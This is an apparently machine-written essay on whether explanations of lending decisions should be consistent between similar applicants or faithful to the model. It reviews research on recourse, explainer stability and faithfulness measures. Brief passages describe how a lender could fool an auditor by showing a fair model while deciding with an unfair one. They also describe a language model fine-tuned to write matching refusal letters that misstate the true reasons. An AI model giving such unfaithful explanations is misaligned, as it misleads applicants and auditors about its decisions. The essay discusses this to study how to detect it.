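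This is good evidence that inconsistency can hide unfairness from an auditor, but weaker evidence that it causes unfairness in ordinary models, because the gap between the groups was created on purpose. In a toy example with an ordinarily trained model, the two starting points led to similar counterfactuals. The first training stage also pushes the model to approve the altered input. Where this succeeds, the original and altered inputs have different outputs, so this report's definition of consistency doesn't cover the pair.

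### Applicants who differ only in a protected attribute

*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) proposes criteria for fair recourse that account for how one feature causes another. It treats fair recourse as complementary to fair prediction. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) likewise concludes that neither fair recourse nor fair prediction implies the other, and describes a case in which the predictions are fair between groups but the recourse isn't.

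The individual version compares a person with a counterfactual twin, who is the same person with a different protected attribute, such as sex or race, and all the consequences of that difference. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who earns at least 50,000, and discrimination by employers lowers women's incomes by 4,000. A woman who earns 41,000 has a male twin who earns 45,000. She would need to earn 9,000 more to be approved, while he would need only 5,000 more, even though the model doesn't use sex as an input.

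*Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) connects this kind of fairness to robustness. Advice is robust in this sense if it would work for everyone in a small region around the person who receives it. This is close to the property that Günther and colleagues define, and it doesn't require people in that region to receive the same advice.

Robustness alone doesn't make the twins' targets equal. If the lender adds a safety margin of 500 to both, the woman needs 9,500 more and the man 5,500, so the difference is still 4,000. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, for linear models and linear causal relations, twins need equally large changes only if the model's score stays the same when the protected attribute and the features it affects change together.

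Their solution is to set the distance between twins to zero. Every region around the woman, however small, then includes her twin, and robust advice has to work for both of them. As the region shrinks, the cost becomes

$$\lim_{\Delta \to 0} r_\Delta(v) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} r(\ddot{v}_a)$$

Here Δ is the size of the region and r_Δ(v) is the cost of the new kind of advice for person v. The set 𝒜 contains the possible values of the protected attribute, v̈_a is the twin with value a, and r is the ordinary cost. Everyone's new cost is the highest ordinary cost among their twins. In the example, the lender tells both twins to earn 9,000 more. The costs are now equal, but the woman has gained nothing, and the man believes he must earn 4,000 more than he actually needs to.

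The result also depends on several assumptions. The lender must know the causal model, which in practice it rarely does. The classifier must stay fixed, and the region must be small. The other categorical features must still count as differences between people, and the model must give both twins the same decision. There must also be a feature that affects the score and that people can change without limit.

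In simulations with three types of model, Ehyaei and colleagues compared the largest difference in cost between twins with the average cost. The difference was 0.55 to 3.4 times the average for ordinary recourse and 0.36 to 2.25 times for ordinary robust recourse. Their own method reduced it to zero in every case, as its definition guarantees. The lower ratios for ordinary robust recourse probably overstate the improvement, because a safety margin raises the average cost, which lowers the ratio even if the difference between twins stays the same.

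Another kind of robustness can instead reduce fairness. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) examines advice that stays valid when the model changes, and finds in both theory and experiments that requiring more of this robustness disproportionately harms underrepresented groups.

Ezzeddine and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to produce a shared list of up to five changes. Each refused applicant picks the easiest one that works for them, so nobody's required effort is set by a twin's. The list should be about equally effective for both groups, meaning that a similar share of each can find a change that works. In their experiments, these shares may differ by at most 10 percentage points. They also want equal choice, meaning that each group has the same number of changes that work for more than 60 per cent of its members.

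The bank could give A and B a shared list, telling both that either 9,500 more in income or 9,500 more in savings would be enough. This would be true for each of them, and they would get the same letter, but the target would be 500 higher than necessary. However, under either measure, a change can work for 80 per cent of each group and still be much harder for one group to make. Both measures are totals for whole groups, so they also don't show whether neighbours get similar advice.

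### Explanations of unequal quality

The complaint about quality is also about groups. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey more than 300 publications on explanation and fairness, and include a measure by Zhao, Wang and Derr that compares average quality:

$$\lvert \bar{q}_1 - \bar{q}_0 \rvert$$

Here q̄₁ and q̄₀ are the average quality of the explanations in the two groups. One way to measure quality is to hide the features that the explanation ranks highest and see how much the model's accuracy falls. If it hardly falls, those features can't have mattered much. An average quality of 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women would give a difference of 0.2.

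Such a difference can arise unintentionally. If a group is small, its members may lie in sparse regions of the data, where LIME's simple models can fit badly and its explanations are noisier. Popoola and Sheppard's survey also covers a measure that compares how much each group's explanations change when the inputs change slightly. If the explanations for women vary in this way while those for men stay the same, the inconsistency itself harms women, because they have less reliable advice to act on. Equality is not a sufficient goal, though, because a bank could also achieve it by making the men's explanations worse.

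### Same outcome, different reasoning

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) is the most direct test so far of the complaint about reasons. It starts with two applicants from different groups with nearly identical finances, and a model that approves both. One approval is mostly due to credit score and income, the other to employment history and collateral. An auditor who looks only at outcomes would find nothing wrong. Popoola and Sheppard call this hidden bias. They also consider it illegal under American lending law, which is a separate question.

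To look for it, they pair each person with someone from the other group who has the same recorded outcome, such as being a good or bad borrower, and is the closest match on a list of financial features. They use real people because changing only the race or sex on someone's record can produce a combination that hardly exists, since race, for example, is correlated with postcode.

They then compute a feature attribution for both people using a method called integrated gradients:

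$$\text{attribution of feature } j = (x_j - b_j) \times \int_0^1 f_j'\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\, dt$$

Here b is a baseline, a reference case that the method compares the applicant x to. The term in brackets is how far x is from the baseline on feature j, and f′ⱼ is the slope of the model's output f with respect to that feature. The integral averages this slope along the straight line from b to x, and t marks the position on that line. A feature gets a large attribution if the applicant is far from the baseline on it and the model's output changes sharply with it.

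The choice of baseline can create differences by itself. Suppose one applicant earns 60,000 in a group that averages 50,000, and the partner earns 62,000 in a group that averages 55,000. If each is compared with their own group's average, the first applicant is 10,000 above the baseline and the partner is 7,000 above it, so the partner appears to get less credit for a higher income. Popoola and Sheppard therefore use one baseline for both, the average of people with the first applicant's group and outcome, which changes the figures to 10,000 and 12,000.

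Finally, they scale both lists of attributions to length 1 and halve the distance between them. The score is 0 if the features matter in the same proportions for both people, about 0.71 if the lists are at right angles, and 1 if the lists are exactly opposed. They also train models to keep this score low by adding its square to the quantity that training minimises, along with a penalty for unequal error rates between the groups.

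| Data and training | Same outcome, different reasoning | Inconsistency score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, ordinary | 67.9% | 0.559 | 0.735 |
| German Credit, for consistency | 17.1% | 0.208 | 0.693 |
| US mortgages, ordinary | 50.7% | 0.360 | 0.998 |
| US mortgages, for consistency | 1.0% | 0.159 | 0.995 |
| Synthetic, ordinary | 38.9% | 0.293 | 0.992 |
| Synthetic, for consistency | 30.0% | 0.275 | 0.996 |

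AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The groups are men and women in German Credit, and white and non-white applicants in the 2024 mortgage data. The paper's text gives the mortgage score after consistency training as 0.26 instead of 0.159. On German Credit, the average score fell from the equivalent of a 68-degree angle between the attributions to about 24 degrees. Three established methods for making outcomes fairer left about 90 per cent of cases in the hidden-bias category, because they made the predictions agree but not the reasons.

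These effects are large, but the way the pairs were matched makes it unclear whether the ordinary models applied different standards to men and women. In German Credit, the pairs match on only seven of the 20 features, such as age and loan size. The matching leaves out savings, credit history and the state of the current account, all of which are in the data.

Two applicants can receive very inconsistent explanations even when a lender applies the same rule to both. Suppose a lender adds up each applicant's income and savings and approves anyone whose total is no more than 10,000 below average. Two applicants both earn 2,000 more than average, and we match them on income alone. One has savings 10,000 above average and the other 10,000 below, and the lender approves both. With the average applicant as the baseline, their attributions for income and savings, in thousands, are (2, 10) and (2,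 −10). The inconsistency score is 0.98, almost the maximum.

Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that a model which treats the groups identically can still score above zero, but they say the quality of the match limits this. Matching can't limit the effect of features it leaves out. In their synthetic data, the correct answer depends only on financial features, with the same weights for both groups, and the ordinary model ranks cases almost perfectly. The model probably learned something close to the correct rule, yet 38.9 per cent of cases still count as hidden bias. The paper also doesn't say how low the score must be for two people's reasoning to count as the same, so the percentages are hard to interpret.

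The improvement after training is less surprising than it looks, because training minimised the same measure used to judge success. None of the rival methods was trained to minimise it. A fairer test, which Popoola and Sheppard leave to future work, would score the models with a different explainer, such as SHAP.

Popoola and Sheppard also suggest that consistent reasoning naturally leads to fairer outcomes. When they trained a model on German Credit with the consistency penalty but without the penalty for unequal error rates, the difference in error rates between men and women fell to zero. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its approvals that were correct with the share of good borrowers it approved, was 0.8235. But 70 per cent of the people in German Credit are good borrowers, so a lender that approved everyone would also have an F1 score of 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) ≈ 0.8235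 and no difference in error rates. The model may have approved everyone. They report that strong consistency penalties pushed the model towards giving everyone nearly the same prediction.

### Fairness between groups without consistency between neighbours

Popoola and Sheppard's survey has a definition that avoids the problem of imperfect pairs, at least in theory:

$$\Pr(e \mid r, a) = \Pr(e \mid r, b) \quad \text{for every } e \text{ and } r$$

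Here e is an explanation that a person might receive, r is the person's values on the features relevant to the decision, and a and b are two values of the protected attribute. Among people with the same relevant features, every explanation must be equally common in both groups. The paper calls this conditional invariance.

The either-or lender that refused A and B passes this test. Its explanations depend only on income and savings, which are both relevant, so a man and a woman with the same income and savings always get the same explanation. A and B get different explanations because their finances differ slightly. By this definition, an explainer can be perfectly fair and still be very inconsistent.

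The same survey also proposes five axioms for fair explanations. The first is stricter, requiring similar explanations for similar people from different groups. The lender would fail this axiom if A and B belonged to different groups and pass if they belonged to the same one, even though each person would receive the same letter in both cases. Conditional invariance fits the complaint about different standards better, because it is violated only when group membership makes the difference. The axiom also requires consistency between similar people, which needs a separate defence.

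Conditional invariance is hard to check. Few people have identical relevant features, and someone has to decide which features are relevant. Popoola and Sheppard also argue that no explainer with access only to a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model meets the definition. A dishonest lender could use a fair model to answer an auditor's queries and an unfair one to decide real applications. The auditor would get the same explanations as from an honest lender.

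## The objection that explanations should follow the model

A bank could meet the demand for consistency by sending similar applicants similar letters that are false. Also requiring the letters to be faithful to the model would prevent this, but the two requirements can conflict. If the model processed two similar applications differently, true accounts of what it did will differ, and the bank can make the letters match only by giving at least one applicant a false account.

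### Neighbours on different branches

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of tests, and the result of each test determines which one comes next. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, describe a tree that first tests whether the second feature is below 3. Two inputs that differ only in this feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches at the first step. The tree will probably decide the two cases on entirely different features, and if so, correct explanations of them should differ too.

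Suppose a lender uses a decision tree that first checks how much an applicant owes. Those who owe less than 3,000 get a loan if they earn at least 50,000, while everyone else needs savings of at least 20,000. Two applicants each earn 45,000 and have savings of 15,000, but one owes 2,990 and the other 3,010. The lender refuses both, the first because of her income and the second because of his savings.

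The lender could make the explanations for A and B both true and consistent by telling each of them about both routes to approval, but that doesn't work here, because more savings wouldn't get the first applicant a loan and more income alone wouldn't get the second one approved. An explainer that averaged over neighbouring cases might produce matching letters that list income and savings as equally important. The first applicant could then spend a year saving another 5,000 and be refused again.

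She would also lose a ground for complaint, because only faithful letters, read side by side, show that a difference of 20 in debt changed the standard the lender applied.

The lender could send everyone the whole tree, which would be a true explanation and the same for all. This works for a tree with three tests, but explainers exist because most models are too complicated to read. Zhou and colleagues point out that the most correct explanation of an output is a complete trace of the computation, which is arguably also the hardest to understand. At the other extreme, an explainer could give every feature an attribution of 0 for every applicant. This would be easy to understand and perfectly consistent, but wrong, because it implies that nothing about the applicants affected the decisions.

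Zhou and colleagues accept that slowly varying explanations are easier to understand, because people generalise from the few they have seen. They show how unreliable such generalising can be, using a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence, SHAP gave the word "memorable" an attribution of 0.48, on a scale from −1 to 1. A reader might infer that every more positive word gets at least as much, but this was true only 3.1 per cent of the time. To be right 90 per cent of the time, the reader would have to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which is too wide to be much use.

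Their remedy leaves the individual explanations unchanged and adds a summary of how much they vary. A lender could similarly tell an applicant how far her explanation applies to people like her. This would stop her from assuming too much about her neighbours' cases, which is part of what the defenders of consistency want, and nobody would get a false explanation.

### Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments

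Most work on measuring inconsistency goes back to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who compared seven explainers. Some, including LIME and SHAP, alter the input and measure how the output responds. Most of the others use the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature.

For ordinary tables of data, they trained random forests (large collections of decision trees). They sampled 200 test cases, explained each with LIME and SHAP, and searched within a distance of 0.1 of each case for the neighbour that changed the explanation most. For COMPAS, they used logistic regression and compared real cases from a test set of about 600. They also tested a classifier of handwritten digits and one of photographs.

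In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's most striking example, a photograph classifier recognised a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. After a barely visible change to the photograph, the probability was 0.7307, but the two saliency maps, which show how much each pixel matters, were very different. They concluded that most explanation methods are not robust, and that those that alter the input are less robust than those that use gradients.

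Searching for the worst neighbour shows that a bad one exists, not that an applicant is likely to have one. On a digit image, though, random noise alone changed some explanations dramatically. The search may also have missed worse neighbours, especially for LIME and SHAP, because it could try only 40 candidates for those two methods and 200 for the others.

It is less clear that the explainers were at fault. In a simple two-dimensional example, LIME and SHAP were stable when they explained a linear model and unstable when they explained a neural network. The mastiff example is even weaker evidence against the explainer. A saliency map of this type shows the model's gradient, so if the two maps differ, the gradient changed.

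A small formula shows how this can happen while the output barely moves:

$$f(x) = x + 0.001 \sin(1000x)$$

The function f(x) = x + sin(1000x)/1000 is a straight line with tiny ripples. Its slope is 1 + cos(1000x), which is 2 at x = 0 and 0 at x ≈ 0.003. The outputs at these two points differ by only about 0.003, but an explainer that reports the slope will correctly show x as very important at the first point and as having no importance at the second.

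Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that whether an explanation should reflect small variations in the model's behavior depends on what the explanation is for. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object in the picture and partly on background noise, which matters more in some images than in others. They doubt that there is an absolute answer to whether an explanation should include the noisy pixels. An engineer debugging the model needs an exact account of what influenced the output, which should probably include the noise. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the phenomenon it models needs the features that the model uses consistently. For that purpose, they suggest, an explanation may even have to be more stable than the model.

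On this view, much of the objection is right. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal is in much the same position as the engineer. If the model turned her down because of an irrelevant quirk in her records, she needs to know that, and an explainer that kept only the stable features would leave it out.

### Telling an unstable explainer from an unstable model

If the explainer causes the variation, removing that variation does not make the explanations less faithful and probably makes them more so. A lender should therefore find out where the variation comes from before choosing between consistency and faithfulness.

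The easiest check is to explain the same case many times, as Conti and colleagues did, because any variation must then come from the explainer's random draws. With a random forest trained on heart-disease data, SHAP's ranking of features was reliable at least as far down the list as LIME's for 74 per cent of patients, and LIME's was reliable at least as far down as SHAP's for 36 per cent (ties count in both figures).

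An explainer can still cause jumps without random draws. For tabular data, LIME can sort each feature into bins, such as ages 30 to 39. Two applicants whose features all fall into the same bins get the same explanation, but two who are almost identical can get completely different ones if a bin edge falls between them. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that this can happen however smoothly the model behaves.

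#### Comparing the explanation with the model's behaviour

For the remaining variation, one approach is to compare how much the explanation changed with how much the model's behaviour changed. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the usual ratio considers only the change in the input. It implicitly assumes that a model behaves the same way on similar inputs. Since an explanation should represent the model's behaviour, they argue, it should vary where that behaviour varies. One of their measures is

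$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \frac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x} \right\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

Here e_x is the explanation for input x, and x′ is a slightly altered copy that the model puts in the same class. The numerator is the size of the percentage change in the attributions. The function h gives the model's score before it becomes a yes or no, and ε_min is a small number that prevents division by zero. Higher values mean less stability. A second version replaces the change in the score with the percentage change in the model's internal representation, the numbers a neural network computes before its output.

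The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explainer. Suppose a neural network has learned the lender's tree and gives the applicants who owe 2,990 and 3,010 the same low score. The explanation changes completely while the score stays the same, so a faithful explainer does very badly under the first version. It will do better under the second if the network processes the two applicants differently inside. Agarwal and colleagues describe a small network that put altered inputs in the same class as the original, although its internal representations of some of them were closer to those of the other class. The classifier's nearly identical probabilities for the mastiff therefore don't prove that it processed both pictures in the same way.

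Agarwal and colleagues tested seven explainers, including a control that assigned importance at random, on the German Credit, COMPAS and Adult data sets. Adult contains census records used to predict income. They took 100 cases from each and made 50 altered copies of each case. No explainer was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, was the most stable and beat the others by 12.7 per cent on average.

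The second version addresses the objection better, but it requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have. The distance between two internal representations is also only a rough guide to whether the model reasoned differently. And because both versions use percentage changes, a trivial change to an attribution close to zero can look enormous.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, found that tests can also wrongly attribute the model's behaviour to the explainer when the model treats similar-looking inputs differently. In one example, adding noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel of an image produced copies that still looked like the original, but the model misclassified about half of them. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85 per cent.

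Kiourti and colleagues instead trained a second network to generate copies that look similar and also get a similar score. They compared well-trained and badly trained models, with accuracies of 83.9 and 56.9 per cent on small photographs and 94.5 and 76.5 per cent on chest X-rays. An older measure ranked integrated gradients last for the good photograph model but fourth for the bad one. The new measure ranked the explainers in the same order for both, which suggests that it depends less on the model's quality. However, a model can still give two cases similar scores for different reasons, as in the tree.

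#### What a smooth model guarantees

Khan and colleagues approach the problem from the other side by working out how much an explanation can vary if the model is smooth. They call an explainer's consistency its astuteness, which is the probability that

$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \le \lambda\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for two random inputs x and x′ no more than a chosen distance apart. Here φ(x) is the explanation for x, and λ sets how fast explanations may change. An astuteness of 1 means that all such pairs meet the condition. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. Khan and colleagues prove that SHAP then has an astuteness of 1 for

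$$\lambda = 2\sqrt{d}\,L$$

where d is the number of features and distances are straight-line distances. The reason is that a SHAP attribution is an average of differences between two outputs, one with the feature included and one without it. Moving to a neighbour can change each output by at most L times the distance, so it can change the difference by at most twice that. The factor √d comes from combining d attributions into one list.

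With nine features and L = 0.1, λ is 2 × √9 × 0.1 = 0.6, so two applicants who are 0.5 apart get explanations at most 0.3 apart. If their exact SHAP values differ by more, the model's output must change faster than 0.1 per unit of distance somewhere, so large jumps in these values are evidence about the model. But SHAP also evaluates the model on inputs with some features removed, and the steep change may occur only among these artificial inputs, which may not resemble any real applicant. With 100 features and the same L, λ rises to 2, which weakens the guarantee. Khan and colleagues also prove versions for other explainers and for models that are smooth only for most pairs, and they acknowledge that their experiments leave room for tighter limits.

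#### Unstable explanations as a warning

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence that variation can give people useful information in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* They trained neural networks on eight tabular data sets and combined three explainers into one ranking of features. For each case, they made about 100 realistic neighbours with the same predicted class. They then averaged the rank correlations between the case's ranking and those of its neighbours, where 1 means identical rankings. In the table, explanations with an average below 0.80 count as unstable. The table also shows how often three networks with comparable accuracy disagreed about the decision.

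| Data | Unstable explanations | Networks disagreed, stable cases | Networks disagreed, unstable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 28.0% | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Adult | 29.5% | 6.2% | 19.3% |
| Bank marketing | 27.7% | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| Dry beans | 18.2% | 4.7% | 4.4% |

In the credit data, more than a quarter of cases had unstable explanations, and the networks disagreed about these cases more than twice as often as about the rest. For many of these applicants, the decision would depend on which network the lender happened to choose. An explainer that smoothed out the instability would remove a warning that the decision might depend on that choice.

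But the warning isn't always reliable. It made no real difference for the beans, and 98.8 per cent of explanations were unstable on a mushroom data set that all three networks classified perfectly. The share of unstable explanations also depends on the 0.80 cutoff and the method for generating neighbours.

### Does consistency cost faithfulness?

SmoothGrad is a good test because it makes explanations consistent by averaging them. Agarwal and colleagues found that it did best on stability. Kiourti and colleagues ranked it second for consistency but last for faithfulness, which they measured by removing sets of features and checking whether the output changed as much as the attributions implied. Integrated gradients did worse than SmoothGrad on consistency but better on faithfulness, and Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a trade-off between the two.

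Earlier findings on averaging are mixed. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey by Subhash, Chen and colleagues, reports that Yeh and colleagues found averaging makes explanations more faithful under certain assumptions, but that Bansal and colleagues found it made them much less faithful in their study.

Both can be right, as the two examples above show. Averaging the slope of the rippled line gives about 1, which predicts the effect of any sizeable change in x better than the true local slopes of 2 and 0. Averaging across the first test in the lender's tree gives an explanation that is wrong for applicants on both sides. Averaging helps when the variation is finer than any change the recipient cares about, and does harm when the model switches from one set of reasons to another.

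Khan and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of SHAP and LIME. The consistency score in the table summarises astuteness over a range of λ. The faithfulness score measures how much the prediction changes when someone alters the features the explainer ranks as important. Higher scores are better for both.

| Model and data | Consistency, SHAP | Consistency, LIME | Faithfulness, SHAP | Faithfulness, LIME |
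|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, synthetic | 0.198 | 0.379 | 0.320 | 0.250 |
| Neural network, home-equity credit | 0.130 | 0.506 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Neural network, COMPAS | 0.276 | 0.515 | 0.274 | 0.232 |
| Neural network, Adult | 0.085 | 0.206 | 0.530 | 0.670 |
| Logistic regression, synthetic | 0.209 | 0.029 | 0.171 | 0.154 |
| Logistic regression, home-equity credit | 0.177 | 0.045 | 0.121 | 0.156 |
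| Logistic regression, COMPAS | 0.160 | 0.352 | 0.128 | 0.108 |
| Logistic regression, Adult | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.391 | 0.420 |

The more consistent explainer was less faithful in five of the eight comparisons, more faithful in two and equal in one. Eight comparisons are too few to establish a trade-off, but they don't support using consistency to pick the more faithful explainer. The consistency scores are also hard to compare, because astuteness uses the raw distance between explanations. Dividing all of an explainer's attributions by ten would raise its score without making it more consistent in any useful sense.

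*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tested MeTFA, a method for stabilising attributions. For two image explainers, the method slightly reduced faithfulness on the usual measures but greatly increased it on new measures that the paper proposes. Whether the method improved faithfulness therefore depends on which measures one accepts.

That problem is general. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that established measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders. One common measure keeps only the features listed in the explanation and checks whether the output stays the same, while another removes those features and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the either-or lender from the first section approves an applicant with an income of 60,000 and savings of 30,000, and the explanation lists only income. The explanation does well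 on the first measure, because income alone is enough for approval. It fails the second, because the lender would still approve her for her savings if income were removed.

Some researchers see consistency as a route to faithfulness. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robustness should help uncover explanations that reflect the model's actual reasoning, since without it there can be several conflicting interpretations of the same behaviour. This is plausible when the variation comes from the explainer, but it can't be a general rule, because the explainer that gives everyone zeros is perfectly robust. Subhash and colleagues recommend maximising robustness subject to a constraint on faithfulness, which seems right for a lender. The lender should choose the most consistent of the explainers that report the model's behaviour equally well, but it shouldn't accept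 a false report to gain consistency.

### Demanding consistency from the model

Defenders of consistency can accept all this and still object to the lender's tree. If a difference of 20 in debt shouldn't change the standard, the lender should change the model. Faithful explanations would then become more consistent without any smoothing.

There is good evidence that this works for feature attributions. Khan and colleagues trained neural networks with no limit, a loose limit or a strict limit on how fast their output could change, and the explanations became more consistent as the limit became stricter. Subhash and colleagues also cite a proof by Tan and Tian that robust models give more robust explanations than non-robust ones.

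Another option is to train the model directly for stable explanations. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) tests a training method called R2ET against small input changes meant to disturb the ranking of features. With an ordinary model, 87.6 per cent of the top eight features stayed in the top eight on Adult and 83.0 per cent on a set of bank records. With one version of R2ET, the figures rose to 97.5 and 100 per cent. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) reports that explanations of R2ET models are at least about as faithful as those of other models. This is the best evidence here that consistency need not reduce faithfulness, and it makes sense because R2ET changes the model itself, and the explanations accurately describe the changed model.

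The figures above are for simple gradients, and the gain doesn't always carry over to other explainers. When the same test used integrated gradients on Adult, the share of top features that survived fell from 71.8 per cent for the ordinary model to 57.3 per cent for the R2ET model. A lender that trained its model this way could therefore show a regulator excellent consistency with one explainer even though the training had made another explainer less consistent.

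Changing the model can also make its predictions worse, as Popoola and Sheppard's consistency training did on German Credit. Accuracy is likely to suffer most where real outcomes change sharply at a threshold. Suppose the share of borrowers who repay jumps from 80 to 95 per cent at the age when a state pension begins. If a model's estimate can rise by only 1 percentage point per month of age, the increase must be spread over 15 months. If the rise is centred on the pension age, the model overestimates repayment by 7.5 points for people just below that age and underestimates it by the same amount for people just above. Lenders may then refuse the older group loans that they would have repaid.

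The reply is strongest against switches that don't reflect a real difference between cases. If borrowers who owe 3,010 are no different from those who owe 2,990, and income and savings matter in the same way for both, the lender loses little by removing the threshold. But if the threshold marks a real difference in risk, removing it makes the model less accurate, so it is better to keep the threshold and explain it.

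Smoothness also doesn't ensure that similar applicants get similar counterfactuals, which Khan and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover. The rule that produced A's and B's explanations can come from a smooth score, the larger of (income − 50) and (savings − 20), with approval at 0 or above. The score difference between two applicants is never more than the distance between them, and A and B both score −9. Their closest counterfactuals are still in different directions and 19 times as far apart as the applicants are. To make the counterfactuals consistent, the lender would have to give up the either-or rule itself, although that rule may be the best description of who repays.

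### Training a language model to write consistent explanations

Written explanations are especially easy to make consistent without making them faithful. A bank might use a language model to write its refusal letters and fine-tune it (train it further) on pairs of similar applicants with matching letters. This would teach the language model what letters should look like, but it wouldn't by itself make them reflect the reasons for the decisions.

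Suppose the bank has 1,000 pairs of refused applicants like the two who owe 2,990 and 3,010. Before fine-tuning, every letter gives the true reason, so none of the pairs match. Afterwards, every letter gives income as the reason. All the pairs now match, so an evaluation that measured only consistency would give the model a perfect score, even though only half the letters are true.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test by Wiegreffe and colleagues that can detect the problem in models that produce a decision and a written explanation together. The tester adds increasing amounts of random noise to the input and records, at each level, how many decisions change and how well the explanations still predict the model's output. If the explanations are tied to the decisions, both should deteriorate at similar levels of noise. A model would fail if its letters continued to give income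 as the reason, in fluent prose, while its decisions flipped back and forth. Passing is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, because false explanations could also deteriorate along with the decisions.

Experiments with feature attributions suggest that the worry is realistic. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that training models with constraints on their attributions could make the attributions more plausible, but made them more faithful only in some cases. A bank that fine-tunes a language model on matching letters should expect the same risk and check the letters against decisions whose true reasons it knows, such as those of a small decision tree.

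## Whether a reason given in one case must hold in the next

Some researchers argue that inconsistent explanations cannot justify decisions. Their argument depends on the premise that a justification should not change radically between similar cases, which they don't defend. Philosophers of law and ethics have long debated the closely related question of whether a reason in one case must also be a reason in the next. The philosophers' work supports part of the premise, but it gives much less support to the idea that a bank should send similar applicants similar explanations.

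### Giving a reason as a commitment

A reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a statin because her patient has high cholesterol. The doctor implies that high cholesterol is a reason to prescribe statins to other patients too, though other considerations may outweigh it. Courts also give reasons that are broader than their decisions. When the US Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives, it reasoned that such laws restrict privacy. Lawyers could then appeal to privacy in cases that had nothing to do with contraception.

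Anyone who gives a reason takes on a presumptive commitment to follow it in later cases. Someone who tells a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children shouldn't be surprised if the friend asks him to support another charity that does the same. He can still decline, perhaps because the charities differ in another way or because he has run out of money, but he should explain why. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because people rely on the reasons a court gives, and it would be wrong for the court to invite that reliance and then undercut it.

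Lawyers call a court unprincipled when it won't apply the reasons it gave in one case to later cases. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce clauses in property deeds that discriminated by race. The Constitution's equality guarantee binds only the state, so the Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes state action whenever the state's courts enforce it. The Court was later unwilling to apply this reasoning to every discriminatory will, or to every owner who used trespass law to exclude people because of their race.

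When the bank tells applicant A that an income of 50,000 would have secured her loan, it commits itself, on Schauer's account, to approving other people who earn 50,000 and are otherwise like her. Applicant B might become one of them. If he reapplied with an income of 50,000 and the bank refused him because of his savings, it would be unprincipled in this sense. But under its rule, the bank would approve him. The commitment concerns how the bank decides B's case and doesn't oblige it to mention income in his letter.

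Schauer notes that judges often reach a conclusion first and then look for the best legal support. Many opinions therefore don't describe how the judge actually decided, but the stated reason still commits the court. An explainer instead shows what led the model to its output, which perhaps nobody at the bank has endorsed as a good reason. The bank is committed to it only once it presents the explainer's output to the applicant as its reason.

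This makes feature attributions risky to give people as reasons. In the sentence classifier that Zhou and colleagues examined, SHAP's score for one positive word was a very poor guide to its scores for more positive words. A bank that presented such a score as a general reason would commit itself to a rule that its own model doesn't follow.

Commitment also has a drawback for courts, because a broad reason limits how they can decide cases they can't foresee. Schauer uses this to explain why courts sometimes prefer narrow reasons, and why the law doesn't always demand reasons at all. The drawback is smaller for a bank, which has already settled how it will decide later cases until it retrains its model.

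### What universalizability rules out

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare based a similar requirement on logic instead of reliance. LeMasters explains in *Hare on Universalizability* that Hare held that anyone who makes a moral judgement must make a similar one about every case that is exactly like the first or like it in the relevant respects. It makes no sense to call one action good and another bad while insisting that they are otherwise the same. Hare called this feature universalizability.

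A universal principle can still be very narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the examples "always tell the truth" and "always give true evidence on oath". The second covers far fewer cases, but both are universal because neither refers to a particular individual. Hare's requirement would therefore let a lender set different standards for people who owe 2,990 and people who owe 3,010, as long as it applied them to everyone and didn't refuse any applicant simply for being that individual.

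The lender meets this requirement because it refuses both A and B and would refuse anyone else with the same finances. Universalizability constrains the judgement and the grounds for it, but not which of those grounds the lender mentions to each applicant.

Don Locke, one of the critics LeMasters discusses, objected that the requirement is trivial, because it amounts to saying that cases are alike unless they are different. A man named Nimrod Q. Poindexter could accept the universal principle that people with that name should rule.

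LeMasters replies that Hare also expects people to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Hare's example is a creditor who wants to send his debtor to prison but owes money himself. If he says he ought to imprison the debtor, he must accept that his own creditor ought to imprison him, which he probably won't. He can argue that the two cases differ, but only by pointing to a difference he would still consider relevant if the roles were reversed.

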